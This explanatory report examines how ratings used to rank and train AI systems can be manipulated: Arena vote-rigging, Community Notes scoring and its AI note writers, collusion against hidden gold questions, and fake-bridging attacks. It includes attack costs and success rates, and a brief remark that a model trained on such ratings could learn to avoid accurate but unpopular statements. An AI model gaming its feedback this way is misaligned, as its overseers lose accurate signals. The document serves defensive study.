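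The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who instead looked up the public leaderboard and voted for the higher-ranked model. The researchers propose publishing slightly incorrect scores, so that attackers who copy the leaderboard also copy its errors and can be detected. Larger errors make attackers easier to catch but the leaderboard less accurate, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish accurate rankings.

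Spreading the attack over many accounts weakens any test of individual users. An account with 100 interactions meets the target only once or twice. Two votes for a popular model are no evidence of dishonesty, and the attacker can vote normally the rest of the time or give the accounts different histories to make them look diverse. The platform would have to look for patterns across accounts, such as a sudden rise in one model's share of wins among new users, though a good new version of the model could produce the same rise.

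Min and colleagues tested three defences against their own attacks. Suspending users who gave the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but attackers can avoid suspension by varying their votes. A test like that of Yangsibo Huang and colleagues worked against one of the more efficient attacks until the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes honestly. It then caught only 20% of attackers and reduced their gain in rank by less than 15%.

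Their last defence discards individual votes that contradict past results. At the strictest setting, it ignored a win for the weaker model whenever the stronger one had at least a 70% chance of winning, but the most efficient attack still gained six places. The filter would also distort honest voting. If the stronger model wins 75% of honest votes, discarding all its defeats makes it appear to win every time. The filter would also make it hard for a weaker model that had improved to rise.

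By January 2025, Arena had bot protection from the security company Cloudflare, rate limits and detection of malicious users. It also discarded votes if a model revealed its name, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Its developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but the simulations suggest that a careful attack could have escaped the detection methods of the time. Both studies show that manipulation was possible, but not that it has happened.

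### One credential per person

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person who has only one such credential, without revealing who the person is. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version in 2001, which they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certificate provider checks each person and issues one identifier, not visibly connected to the person's name, for each "arena", such as a group of related forums. Someone banned from a forum can't rejoin it, or join another in the same arena, under a new identifier, but nobody can connect their activity in that arena with what they do elsewhere.

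People may be reluctant to give their passport to a chatbot company that also stores their private conversations. With an anonymous credential, the company could count each person once when collecting feedback and keep a lasting reputation score for them without learning their name. It could also trust newcomers sooner, because they couldn't be banned users returning under new accounts.

The provider becomes the authority that Douceur said a large system needs, so the scheme is only as reliable as the provider's checks. A provider that let existing members vouch for new ones would again let fake accounts vouch for one another. People could also rent out their credentials, as they now rent out labelling accounts. An attacker who needed 450 accounts would have to find 450 willing people, which is harder to do quickly or secretly than creating 450 email addresses. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues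 concede that a wealthy attacker could hire many people to vote and would be almost impossible to stop.

### Proof of purchase

Some platforms accept ratings only from people who have bought what they are rating. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) tested the effect of this rule by comparing reviews of the same hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked through it, while TripAdvisor accepted them from anyone. The researchers reasoned that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains most from faking reviews, because a large chain risks more if it gets caught.

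These independent hotels had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and hotels near them had more negative ones. This fits with some owners praising their own hotels and attacking their neighbours' on the site where posting was free. The evidence is indirect, because the economists couldn't tell which reviews were fake. But comparing each hotel's reviews across the two sites rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that independent hotels are just better.

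An AI company could similarly count only ratings from paying subscribers. At an assumed $20 a month, 450 subscriptions would cost $9,000 for one month, more than 450 cheap accounts but less than 450 accounts at $50 each. A subscription is also a weaker safeguard than a hotel booking, because an attacker can use one subscription to submit many ratings, while a booking normally allows only one review. The company would therefore need to limit the ratings from each subscriber, and it would lose all ratings from free users.

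## How does Community Notes weight its raters, and how do AI-written notes fare?

Community Notes, the fact-checking scheme on X, is free for raters, who earn influence through their track record. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging.

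X publishes the Community Notes scoring code and releases the notes, ratings and contributor data daily, so outsiders can investigate questions about raters that they can only guess at for an AI laboratory. Since September 2025, volunteers have also rated notes written by AI programs, which makes Community Notes a large public system for collecting human feedback on AI outputs.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by members of X's Community Notes team, reports 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes by January 2025. About 60% of the ratings were "Helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had reached Helpful status. Another 4% had been judged Not Helpful, and the remaining 88% were still labelled Needs More Ratings.

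### Earning and losing influence

New contributors can rate notes immediately but have to earn the right to write them. When Twitter (now X) announced this rule in 2022, newcomers started with a Rating Impact of zero and could write notes once they reached five. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Social Media Today, rating a note before it has a status raises a contributor's Rating Impact if the rating matches the status the note eventually gets, and lowers it if it doesn't. Newcomers also needed a verified phone number from a trusted US carrier, six months on the platform and no recent rule violations.

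The company later extended the rule to people who had joined before it existed. In the announcement, reproduced in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, it said the requirement had "increased average note quality so much" that everyone should meet it, but gave no figures. Contributors who repeatedly write notes that end up rated Not Helpful also see their score fall and may be temporarily locked out of writing.

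A contributor's record also decides whether their ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of X's guide that survives in an undated copy, gives the formula for a rater's helpfulness score:

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of the rater's "valid" ratings, $s$ is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and $h$ is the number of notes the rater called helpful that other contributors overwhelmingly considered harassing or abusive. A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status. X releases the rating data after 48 hours, so without this rule people could raise their scores by copying old results.

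The cutoff on that page is 0.66. A rater with 30 matches out of 40 scores 0.75 and passes, but calling a single abusive note helpful would lower the score to 0.50. Raters also need at least ten ratings, and those who write notes must have a good enough record as writers. One test for writers takes the share of their notes that became Helpful, subtracts five times the share that became Not Helpful, and requires a result of at least zero. Someone with five Helpful notes therefore passes with one Not Helpful note but not with two. X revises its rules often, and these cutoffs may have changed.

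The 0.66 cutoff is less demanding than it looks. In Selvam and colleagues' data, 66% of the notes that had reached a verdict were Helpful. Someone who marked every note helpful without reading it would score about 0.66 before any penalty for abusive notes, if their ratings were spread evenly over those notes. Because the score measures agreement with the eventual outcome, it also penalizes a careful rater who spots a flaw that everyone else misses.

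According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), the core model, which handles most notes in countries where the scheme is well established, calculates its scores twice. After the first run, it removes raters who have not shown that they can identify notes that people with different viewpoints support. Models for particular topics skip this step because it would leave them with too few ratings, so raters excluded from the core model may still have some influence there.

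### How the core model separates quality from viewpoint

The core model learns four things from the ratings: the overall mean, how lenient each rater is, how good each note is, and where raters and notes stand on a single scale of viewpoint. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Selvam and colleagues give the model's prediction for rater $u$ and note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

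where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ the rater's leniency, $i_n$ the note's quality, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The last term is positive when the two viewpoints are on the same side of the scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. Nobody tells the model anyone's politics. It finds the scale that best explains which raters tend to disagree, and which end counts as positive is arbitrary.

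A note normally needs a quality score above 0.40 to appear on X. In the invented example below, two notes each have 18 helpful ratings out of 20. The overall mean is 0.4, every rater is equally lenient, and half the scheme's raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other half −1.

| | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
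| First note | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Second note | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first note's average rating is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. After subtracting the overall mean, quality plus viewpoint must equal 0.6, and quality minus viewpoint −0.4. This gives a quality of 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.50, so the model attributes most of the note's support to its viewpoint, and X doesn't show it. The second note averages 0.9 on both sides, which gives a viewpoint of 0 and a quality of 0.50, so it passes, although a simple majority vote would have treated the two notes alike.

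In this example, each side counts equally, so the two people who disliked the first note have as much influence on its quality score as the 18 who liked it. The real model softens this effect by penalizing large values, which keeps a few ratings from producing extreme values. The penalty also matters when only one side has voted. If only the 18 supporters had rated the note, their votes would determine that quality and viewpoint add up to 0.6, but not how to divide the total. Equal penalties on the two would make each about 0.30, which is still too low.

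Bridging makes it pointless to recruit more raters from one side, but it doesn't show that a note is true. Both sides may share a mistake, and a correct note may fail because one side dislikes it. The model also places newcomers near zero, the middle of the viewpoint scale, until they have rated enough notes. At exactly zero, the viewpoint term vanishes, so the model can't attribute a newcomer's support for a note to shared politics.

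### Giving careful raters more weight

X's filter either counts a rater or ignores them. Every rater it counts has the same weight in the formula, whether they barely pass or have an excellent record. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, April 2026) proposes weighting raters by how well their ratings track the quality of notes.

The existing model in effect subtracts the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term from each rating, then averages the remainders to get the note's quality. If a rater marks everything helpful, leniency explains all of their ratings, so their remainders are close to zero. Those remainders still count in the average and pull every note's score towards zero.

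Goyal and colleagues add one number for each rater, $\rho_u$, which multiplies the note's quality:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n$$

If $\rho_u$ is 1 for everyone, this is the existing model. If it is 0, the rater's ratings are unrelated to quality and don't affect the quality score. Suppose two raters with a $\rho$ of 1.21 each have 0.5 left after the subtraction, and a third with a $\rho$ of 0.48 has −0.4. Ignoring the penalties, the existing model would give the note a quality of 0.20. The new one gives 0.32, because it gives the third rater less weight.

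The model learns $\rho$ from each rater's whole history. If $d_{un}$ is what remains of a rating after the subtraction, the estimate is

$$\rho_u = \frac{\sum_n d_{un}\, i_n + \lambda}{\sum_n i_n^2 + \lambda}$$

or zero if this is negative. The sums run over every note the person has rated. The first sum is large when the person rates good notes higher than bad ones, and close to zero when their ratings are unrelated to quality. The constant $\lambda$ keeps newcomers near 1 until there is evidence against them.

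With the paper's settings, $\lambda$ is about 2.2. If a note's quality score is typically 0.2 away from zero (an assumed figure), a rater whose ratings are worthless would still have a $\rho$ of about 0.85 after ten ratings, 0.35 after 100 and 0.05 after 1,000. The method would therefore do little against someone who uses many new accounts a few times each. Goyal and colleagues point out that the starting value could be 0 instead, so that raters would have to earn their influence. Notes would then probably take longer to get a reliable score. Friedman and Resnick analysed the same choice about how to treat newcomers.

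Goyal and colleagues tested a simpler scheme that gives more weight to raters whose behaviour the model predicts well. It favoured extremists, because people who always vote with their own side are easy to predict. Dawid and Skene's method could have a similar problem, because it treats agreement as reliability whatever the reason for it. With $\rho$, the model accounts for viewpoint first, and the resulting weights are almost uncorrelated with how extreme a rater is (−0.075).

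### Does the weighting work?

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million real ratings from about 412,000 people on 365,000 notes, all given in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They first checked whether tracking quality is a stable trait by randomly splitting each person's ratings in half and measuring it in each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, who made up 44% of the raters in this test. The weights are therefore well supported for very active raters but fairly uncertain for many others.

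Most raters' weights hardly change. The median new weight is 1.01 times the existing one, and even the lowest 1% of raters keep up to about half of theirs. Yet across the sample sizes tested, the method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. It needed about 15 ratings per note to match the existing model's accuracy at 20, and about 96 to match its accuracy at 160. Faster verdicts would be valuable to X because a note does less good after a false post has spread.

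The saving may not apply to most notes. Goyal and colleagues used only notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, and calculated the saving from random samples of those ratings instead of the first ones to arrive. They also measured accuracy by how close each model's early score came to its own later score, so a model that quickly settled on the wrong answer would have done well. To check for this, they simulated ratings for notes whose true quality they knew. When 30% of the simulated raters were bad, the new model's error was 26% lower than the existing one's. But the simulated bad raters behaved exactly as the new model assumes, which gave it an advantage.

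The new method's improvement over X's actual system could also be smaller than in these tests. The "existing model" in the tests is a single run of the core formula, and the paper doesn't describe applying the filter that X uses between its two runs. X's system already removes some of the raters whom the new method would discount.

Goyal and colleagues ran two kinds of attack on the real data. In the first, they replaced the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters with partisan votes, random votes or constant approval. These raters' average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters stayed at 1 or slightly above. A randomly chosen honest rater had a higher weight than a randomly chosen attacker about 96% of the time.

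The second attack was coordinated. The researchers formed 100 groups of established raters who shared a viewpoint, and had every member of a group rate the same good notes from the other side as not helpful. The table shows how far this moved the attacked notes' quality scores, in standard deviations:

| Attackers in each group | Typical shift, existing model | Typical shift, new model | Reduction |
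|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 17% |

The paper reports reductions of 8% to 39% in the square of the shift. The table takes square roots, which makes the reductions smaller. The method clearly identifies people who always rate badly, but it protects much less against people with good records who lie about selected notes.

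Goyal and colleagues warn that an attacker could rate many notes honestly to build up a reputation and then exploit it on a few targets. A coordinated group could also shift the quality scores that the model uses to calculate every rater's reputation. One remedy they suggest is to give recent ratings more weight, so that a good reputation fades unless the rater maintains it. That would limit how long an attacker could save up influence, but it would barely hinder someone who attacked soon after building a reputation.

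The paper proposes the method but doesn't report that X has adopted it. X invites outsiders to suggest alternative scoring algorithms, and the method needs only the ratings data X already has.

### Notes by AI writers

Developers can enrol an AI program in Community Notes to propose notes automatically. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* quotes X as saying that the programs, like people, "must earn the ability to write notes", and reports that they can lose abilities they have earned. Analytics India Magazine adds that they must pass an admission threshold and cannot rate notes. This ban stops AI writers from approving one another's work.

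The most detailed figures on how AI-written notes fare come from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026 by the R Street Institute, a think tank. In that period, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. Their monthly output rose from 93 notes in the first month to 8,109 in February 2026, while people continued to write between 54,000 and 70,000 a month.

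| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notes that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes judged Helpful, among those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used for each displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

AI notes did better than human notes in every main subject area, including politics, where X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes. Raters praised the AI notes for their directness, sources and neutral tone, and most often complained that a note was unnecessary. Every AI note cited at least one source, as X requires of notes submitted by programs, compared with 88% of human notes. Many of the AI notes' sources were news agencies and professional fact-checkers, so the AI writers depended on research that people had already done.

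AI writers and people chose different posts, so these figures don't show that an AI would write a better note than a person about the same post. AI writers concentrated on posts they considered misleading, while nearly 18% of human notes said a post was not misleading. People also wrote many notes about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers mostly didn't cover.

The choice of posts could explain much of the difference. About 20% of AI notes reached a verdict, compared with 13% of human notes (the first row of the table divided by the second). This gap contributes more to the AI writers' higher display rate than their better results among notes that reached one. Writers who pick popular posts will find more raters, and X encourages AI writers to work on posts for which users have requested a note. A fair test would have AI programs and people write about the same posts and show each note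 to similar raters.

The R Street Institute treats the 88.8% success rate as a measure of quality and suggests that nearly twice as many corrections could reach users if raters paid more attention to writers with high success rates. That assumes the unrated notes are as good as the rated ones. Raters choose what to rate, so the notes they skipped may be duller or less necessary. The success rate also leaves out notes that X holds back because their support came mostly from one side, even though those notes have not yet won enough support from both sides.

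The AI results also depend heavily on a few accounts. Seven of the 24 wrote more than 2,000 notes each, and all seven had success rates above 86%. Two smaller accounts had rates of only 32% and 46%, well below the human average. Volunteer raters can therefore distinguish good AI writers from bad ones, which is necessary if AI writers are to earn the right to write notes. But a consistent bias in one of the prolific accounts could affect thousands of notes before it showed in the account's record.

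### Community ratings as training feedback

In an announcement quoted by Adobe, X said that community ratings could help develop AI agents that are more accurate and less biased. According to an unofficial copy of posts by Community Notes, the best AI writers can now get feedback on how people rated their notes. Selvam and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues among research on integrating language models into Community Notes.

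Training a model on these ratings would resemble RLHF, except that the developer could use the bridged quality score as the reward. A reward model that pooled everybody's votes would score the two notes in the earlier example equally, since 90% of raters liked each. Their bridged scores would be 0.10 and 0.50, so an AI trained on those scores would learn to write notes that both sides accept. It would gain less from flattering the larger side, but it could still learn to avoid accurate statements that one side dislikes.

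It is too early to say whether such feedback improves the notes. The share of AI notes that X displayed stayed between 17.5% and 20.2% from October 2025 to February 2026. It showed no clear improvement, although new programs and harder posts could have hidden one. X doesn't disclose which models operate the accounts, so outsiders can't compare those that learn from ratings with those that don't. Most notes never reach a verdict, which limits how much an AI writer can learn from final statuses alone.

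Training AI writers on the ratings would increase the harm that manipulating them could do. At present, a group that pushes a bad note above the 0.40 threshold gets that note displayed. If an AI writer learned from those ratings, the group could also influence notes its members had never rated.

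## What happens when trusted raters collude?

Colluding raters can steer a result even if each would pass every individual check. They may be real people with one account each, genuine identity documents and good records. A personhood credential doesn't stop them, because it only proves that the accounts belong to different people. Their judgements aren't independent, and a platform can't detect that by examining one rater at a time.

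Unlike one person running ten fake accounts, ten people who collude have to find and trust one another, and any of them may reveal the scheme. But many raters are already in touch. Online workers use forums to recommend tasks and compare rates of pay, and people who support the same party often follow the same social media accounts.

### Pooling gold questions

Gold questions work only if raters can't tell them from ordinary ones. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, pointed out that a group of workers can often identify them by comparing the questions each has seen. Gold questions are expensive to write, so a client makes a small set and shows each one to many workers, while an ordinary question goes to only a few. A question that many workers in the group have seen is therefore probably gold.

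The paper modelled a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones, using CrowdFlower's default settings. Each new worker took a quiz of ten gold questions and then saw pages with nine ordinary questions and one gold one. Three workers answered each ordinary question. According to the paper, 50 workers who pooled information and completed just one page each could recognise more than 99.9% of the gold questions.

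That figure looks too high. With these settings, about a fifth of the gold questions would have come up three times or fewer by then, and an ordinary question can also come up three times. Reaching 99.9% would take about 115 workers. But the job needs almost 670 workers at one page each, so the group would still recognise nearly all the gold questions early on.

A fuller study, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), replayed the records of a real job in which 336 workers had classified sentences by political topic and position. It assumed that all the workers colluded, worked out answers only to the questions the group had identified as gold, and guessed the rest. Their average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% needed to stay on the job. When there were fewer gold questions, or fewer workers per ordinary question, the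 group could finish in a fifth of the usual time by working out about two answers in ten. The workers would have passed the client's tests even though most of their other answers were guesses. In a larger job with 76,183 judgements, colluders saved about half their time.

If only 10% of the workers had colluded, they would have seen too few of the gold questions to save much time. Preference training may be more vulnerable to collusion than these jobs were, because developers usually collect only one label per comparison. Colluders could therefore recognize any comparison that two of them had seen as a likely gold question.

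Checco and colleagues also tested what workers do when they know which questions are gold. They recruited 244 people from 46 countries to sort customer reviews by whether they mentioned a problem with size or fit, with one gold question on each page of five. When a tool correctly marked every gold question, average accuracy rose from 79% to 87%, and the time per page didn't change significantly. Workers spent longer on the marked questions, but after the first three pages they still got 92% of the unmarked questions right, compared with 64% for workers without the tool. A version of the tool that missed a third of the gold questions, and was unsure about another third, made no measurable difference.

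This is reassuring about paid workers, but the client supplied the tool and the workers knew they were in an experiment, so they had reason to behave well. Someone who wanted to change a model could use the same knowledge to decide where it was safe to lie.

The researchers considered eight defences, most of them expensive or easy to evade. Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would make them harder to identify but add about 54% to the cost of collecting labels. Giving each ordinary question to more workers also costs money and helps less. In a simulation, always choosing the gold question that workers had seen least, instead of a random one, made no significant difference. A client could keep generating new gold questions or disguise its pages so that software can't match them, but both take a lot of work to set up.

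A client could also look for workers who answer unusually fast or treat gold questions differently from other questions. This can penalise honest workers who are quick, and colluders can adapt to it. Keeping the same workers for longer seems the most attractive defence. With fewer newcomers there are fewer entry quizzes, so each gold question comes up less often. Experienced workers also tend to do better work.

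Another possibility is to stop hiding the tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested gold questions that workers could recognise as tests. Testing both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality up better than either alone, and adding consequences such as warnings and bonuses helped further. Visible tests can motivate careless workers, but they can't catch a rater who answers them correctly and lies elsewhere. Hidden tests have the same weakness once a group has identified them.

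### Outvoting the honest raters

Some platforms judge raters by how well they agree with each other instead of using gold questions, and colluders can fake that agreement. Ueda and colleagues added simulated workers to four real datasets until these workers supplied half of all labels. The Dawid-Skene method and GLAD, a related method that also estimates how difficult each question is, performed well when the added workers answered at random. Both became significantly less accurate when the added workers all gave the same randomly chosen answer to each question. If a platform pays people for agreeing, colluders may earn more than honest raters.

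To counter collusion, the researchers gave less weight to workers who answered a large share of the questions. This consistently improved accuracy, but the simulated colluders were unusually easy to discount because they answered every question. The method would not have singled out a group whose members answered no more questions than anyone else.

Random assignment is a stronger protection. Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 raters collude, and five raters judge each item. If the platform assigns raters at random, colluders will form a majority on fewer than 1% of items. If raters choose their own items, three colluders can control any item that only two other people rate. Community Notes on X lets people choose what they rate, so it needs some other protection against organised groups.

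### Making one group look like two sides

Bridging gives some protection against collusion because a group gains little by recruiting more raters from its own side. But the algorithm infers people's viewpoints only from their past ratings. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, showed that coordinated accounts can acquire rating histories that make them look like independent people with opposing views.

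In a simulation, 100 accounts under common control had each rated 100 notes. The algorithm placed the accounts across the viewpoint scale, from about −0.4 to 0.4. If such accounts later support the same note, the algorithm counts their support as agreement between different sides.

The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push real notes over the display threshold of 0.40. They used X's public data from January 2025 and looked at notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table shows the share of notes for which fewer than ten ratings would have been enough:

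| Notes with a quality score below | Accounts with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Accounts with viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| −0.05 (the cutoff for Not Helpful) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (everything below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

In the paper's main result, colluding raters could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold this way, but only with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. With the viewpoints they did reach, the share is 7.0%. "Lower-quality" means only that a note scored below the median, so some of these notes may have been accurate but lacked support. With so few ratings, the raters could not push over any note that scored low enough to count as Not Helpful.

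The test covered only the core algorithm, without X's other protections, so these percentages don't show how often an attack on X would succeed. The calculation also stops once a note crosses the threshold, whereas on X a newly displayed note attracts more ratings from ordinary contributors, which may push it back below. However, the researchers used an approximate method to count the ratings needed, and a skilled attacker might need fewer.

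The same approach could remove many displayed notes with a handful of ratings. X has a small safeguard: a displayed note loses its status only when its score falls somewhat below the original threshold, to 0.39 in some cases.

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of pushing up a single note at $30.50. Ten accounts need ten phone numbers, which cost $3 a month each on a cheap prepaid plan, and casting ten ratings takes about 50 cents of labour. The estimate excludes building the rating histories. At the same five cents per rating, 100 past ratings for each of the ten accounts would add $50. An attacker also has to plan ahead, because the accounts must be at least six months old, but can reuse them for other notes. A group of real volunteers would avoid most of the expense because they already have phones and accounts.

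### Suppressing helpful notes

A group can keep a note off X by preventing it from getting enough support, and doesn't need to imitate both sides to do so. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested this by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Each dataset had 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, each note with a known helpfulness. Some raters were "bad", meaning they judged poor notes honestly but marked down notes that were good enough to display.

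In one version, bad raters acted independently and marked down every helpful note. When about 12% of all raters consistently did this, none of the truly helpful notes appeared. In the other, they coordinated and marked down only helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint scale. The damage became noticeable at about 5% of raters. At about 20%, the algorithm withheld all of the targeted side's helpful notes. The share of that side's notes that appeared fell from around 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected.

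X's filter, which removes raters who too often disagree with notes' final status, failed once bad raters were numerous enough to change that status. In the test with independent bad raters, it worked well while there were few of them. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, their ratings matched the outcomes they had changed, so the filter kept them. The Dawid-Skene method fails in a similar way when most raters share an error, but a small minority was enough for X's filter to fail.

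Political division made suppression easier. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the simulated raters were and whether they preferred to rate notes from their own side. The algorithm was most robust when raters were not polarised and rated notes from both sides equally.

X's data from June 2025 contain ratings by 1.15 million contributors, so 5% would be about 58,000 people and 20% about 230,000. But the simulated raters rated randomly assigned notes and tried to suppress about half of all the helpful ones. A real group can target only the few notes it wants to suppress, so it could be much smaller and still supply a large share of the ratings on those notes.

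The simulation also gave the attackers an advantage, because they always knew which notes should appear. Even without attackers, the algorithm withheld 30–40% of helpful notes, partly because most notes had few ratings. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it withheld only about 1%.

Truong and colleagues suggest that a sudden fall in the number of displayed notes from one side could be a warning sign. To notice it, a platform would need a separate way to classify notes by side, because the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack. The researchers also propose looking for raters who persistently undervalue notes that get displayed. This might catch bad raters the current filter misses, but it could also remove people who sincerely disagree with the majority.

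### Coordination or ordinary disagreement?

Real ratings show a pattern that resembles the simulated suppression. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified users or people with many followers.

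When a note was displayed, the rate of new ratings immediately rose by 39%. The increase was about 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for those that stayed. After a note appeared, raters whose histories were similar to its writer's became more favourable towards it, while those with opposing histories became less so.

Opponents' ratings changed only slightly in absolute terms, by about one additional net downvote every three hours for notes that later disappeared. Yet when the researchers reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings, the scores of these notes rose considerably.

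Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised or strategic rating explains the notes' disappearance better than poor quality does. They have good evidence that ratings polarised after the notes were displayed, but weaker evidence that this made the final verdicts wrong. Removing its critics will raise almost any note's score, and bridging is meant to make their opposition count. Some notes may also have appeared too early because their first raters were unrepresentative. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

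The news site Indicator found stronger evidence of coordination among five accounts, which acted together during the 2024 UK election to protect 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. The group posted notes saying that the tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. Indicator believes this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

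The identical wording is the strongest evidence of coordination. A committed Conservative acting alone might also have voted against nearly every correction, but people who share an opinion rarely write the same sentences. Either the accounts' owners worked together or one person ran several of them. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts, and neither X nor the Conservative and Labour press offices answered its requests for comment.

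It is harder to tell how much the group achieved. Some of the corrective notes survived, but more disappeared than usual. Political notes are less stable than most, though, and other Conservative supporters may have voted against the same ones. A direct test would be to rerun X's public scoring code without the five accounts' ratings and count how many notes came back. Indicator also acknowledges that the group's arguments were not always wrong, so some of the notes may have deserved to disappear.

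Whether a note's opponents coordinated may make little difference to the note. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, bad raters did enormous damage while acting independently. But the distinction matters when a platform decides how to respond. Banning an organised group removes votes that only appear to be independent, whereas banning everyone who votes along party lines would remove the disagreement that bridging needs to work.

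### Detecting groups and limiting their choices

X uses a method called clique detection, which looks for coordinated groups by examining which people rate the same notes. X can then discard suspicious ratings, or recalculate notes' scores without them to find which notes depended on them. Selvam and colleagues consider this the most suitable protection against their attack, because a group that uses the same accounts on many notes leaves an increasingly visible pattern. There is much less evidence to detect when a group acts only once.

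Shared activity alone is weak evidence of collusion. Chuai and colleagues' full dataset contains about 437,000 notes and 583,000 raters, who rated an average of 60 notes each. If everyone had rated exactly 60 notes chosen at random, probably no two people would have had five notes in common. In fact, some 78 million pairs did, because many people rate notes on the same popular posts and a few people rate a great many. To avoid punishing these people, a platform has to look for further signs, such as unusual timing or copied text.

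X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note's score then falls below a safeguard threshold, X holds the note back until it gets more ratings. This could catch accounts that a group uses heavily. Another rule requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, but it does little against a group whose accounts already appear to come from both sides.

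Selvam and colleagues added another protection, called population sample filtering, to X. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications or a feed of notes that need help. It then calculates a second quality score from these requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. Colluders with excellent records can still rate any note they like, but they can't choose which ones X asks them to rate.

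If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample. That would raise the estimated cost of pushing up one note from about $30 to $3,000. The 1% is only an example, and the estimate comes from a formula, not an attack on the live system. As the researchers describe it, the filter can block a note that a group has promoted, but it can't restore one that a group has voted down.

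## Can rules be set so that honest rating pays best?

A platform can write its rules so that raters do best by being honest, instead of trying to catch dishonest ones. The right rules depend on whether a rater cares how the model behaves. A paid rater who doesn't care may skip the reading to save effort, and a well-designed bonus can make the reading worthwhile. A rater who does care may exaggerate to shift the model toward their own preferences, and would probably give up a small bonus to do so. Whether that rater does best by being honest depends on how the developer combines everyone's labels.

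### Paying raters by comparing their answers

Peer prediction pays raters by comparing their reports with those of other raters, so it doesn't require known correct answers. The simplest version pays for agreement, but that can reward dishonest ratings. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are safe and each rater judges an answer correctly 80% of the time. Because unsafe answers are rare, a rater who judges an answer unsafe is right only 31% of the time, and another rater will call the same answer safe 62% of the time. The rater can therefore expect to earn more by misreporting it as safe.

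Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this problem by treating each report as a prediction about another rater's report. In the example, reporting a fault counts as predicting a 38% chance that the next rater will report one too, and reporting no fault counts as predicting a 22% chance. The platform scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to people who state their true probabilities. One such rule subtracts the squared error from 1. Under this rule, a rater who has noticed a fault scores 0.763 on average by reporting it and 0.735 by hiding it. The difference is small, but the platform can pay enough per point to make careful work worthwhile.

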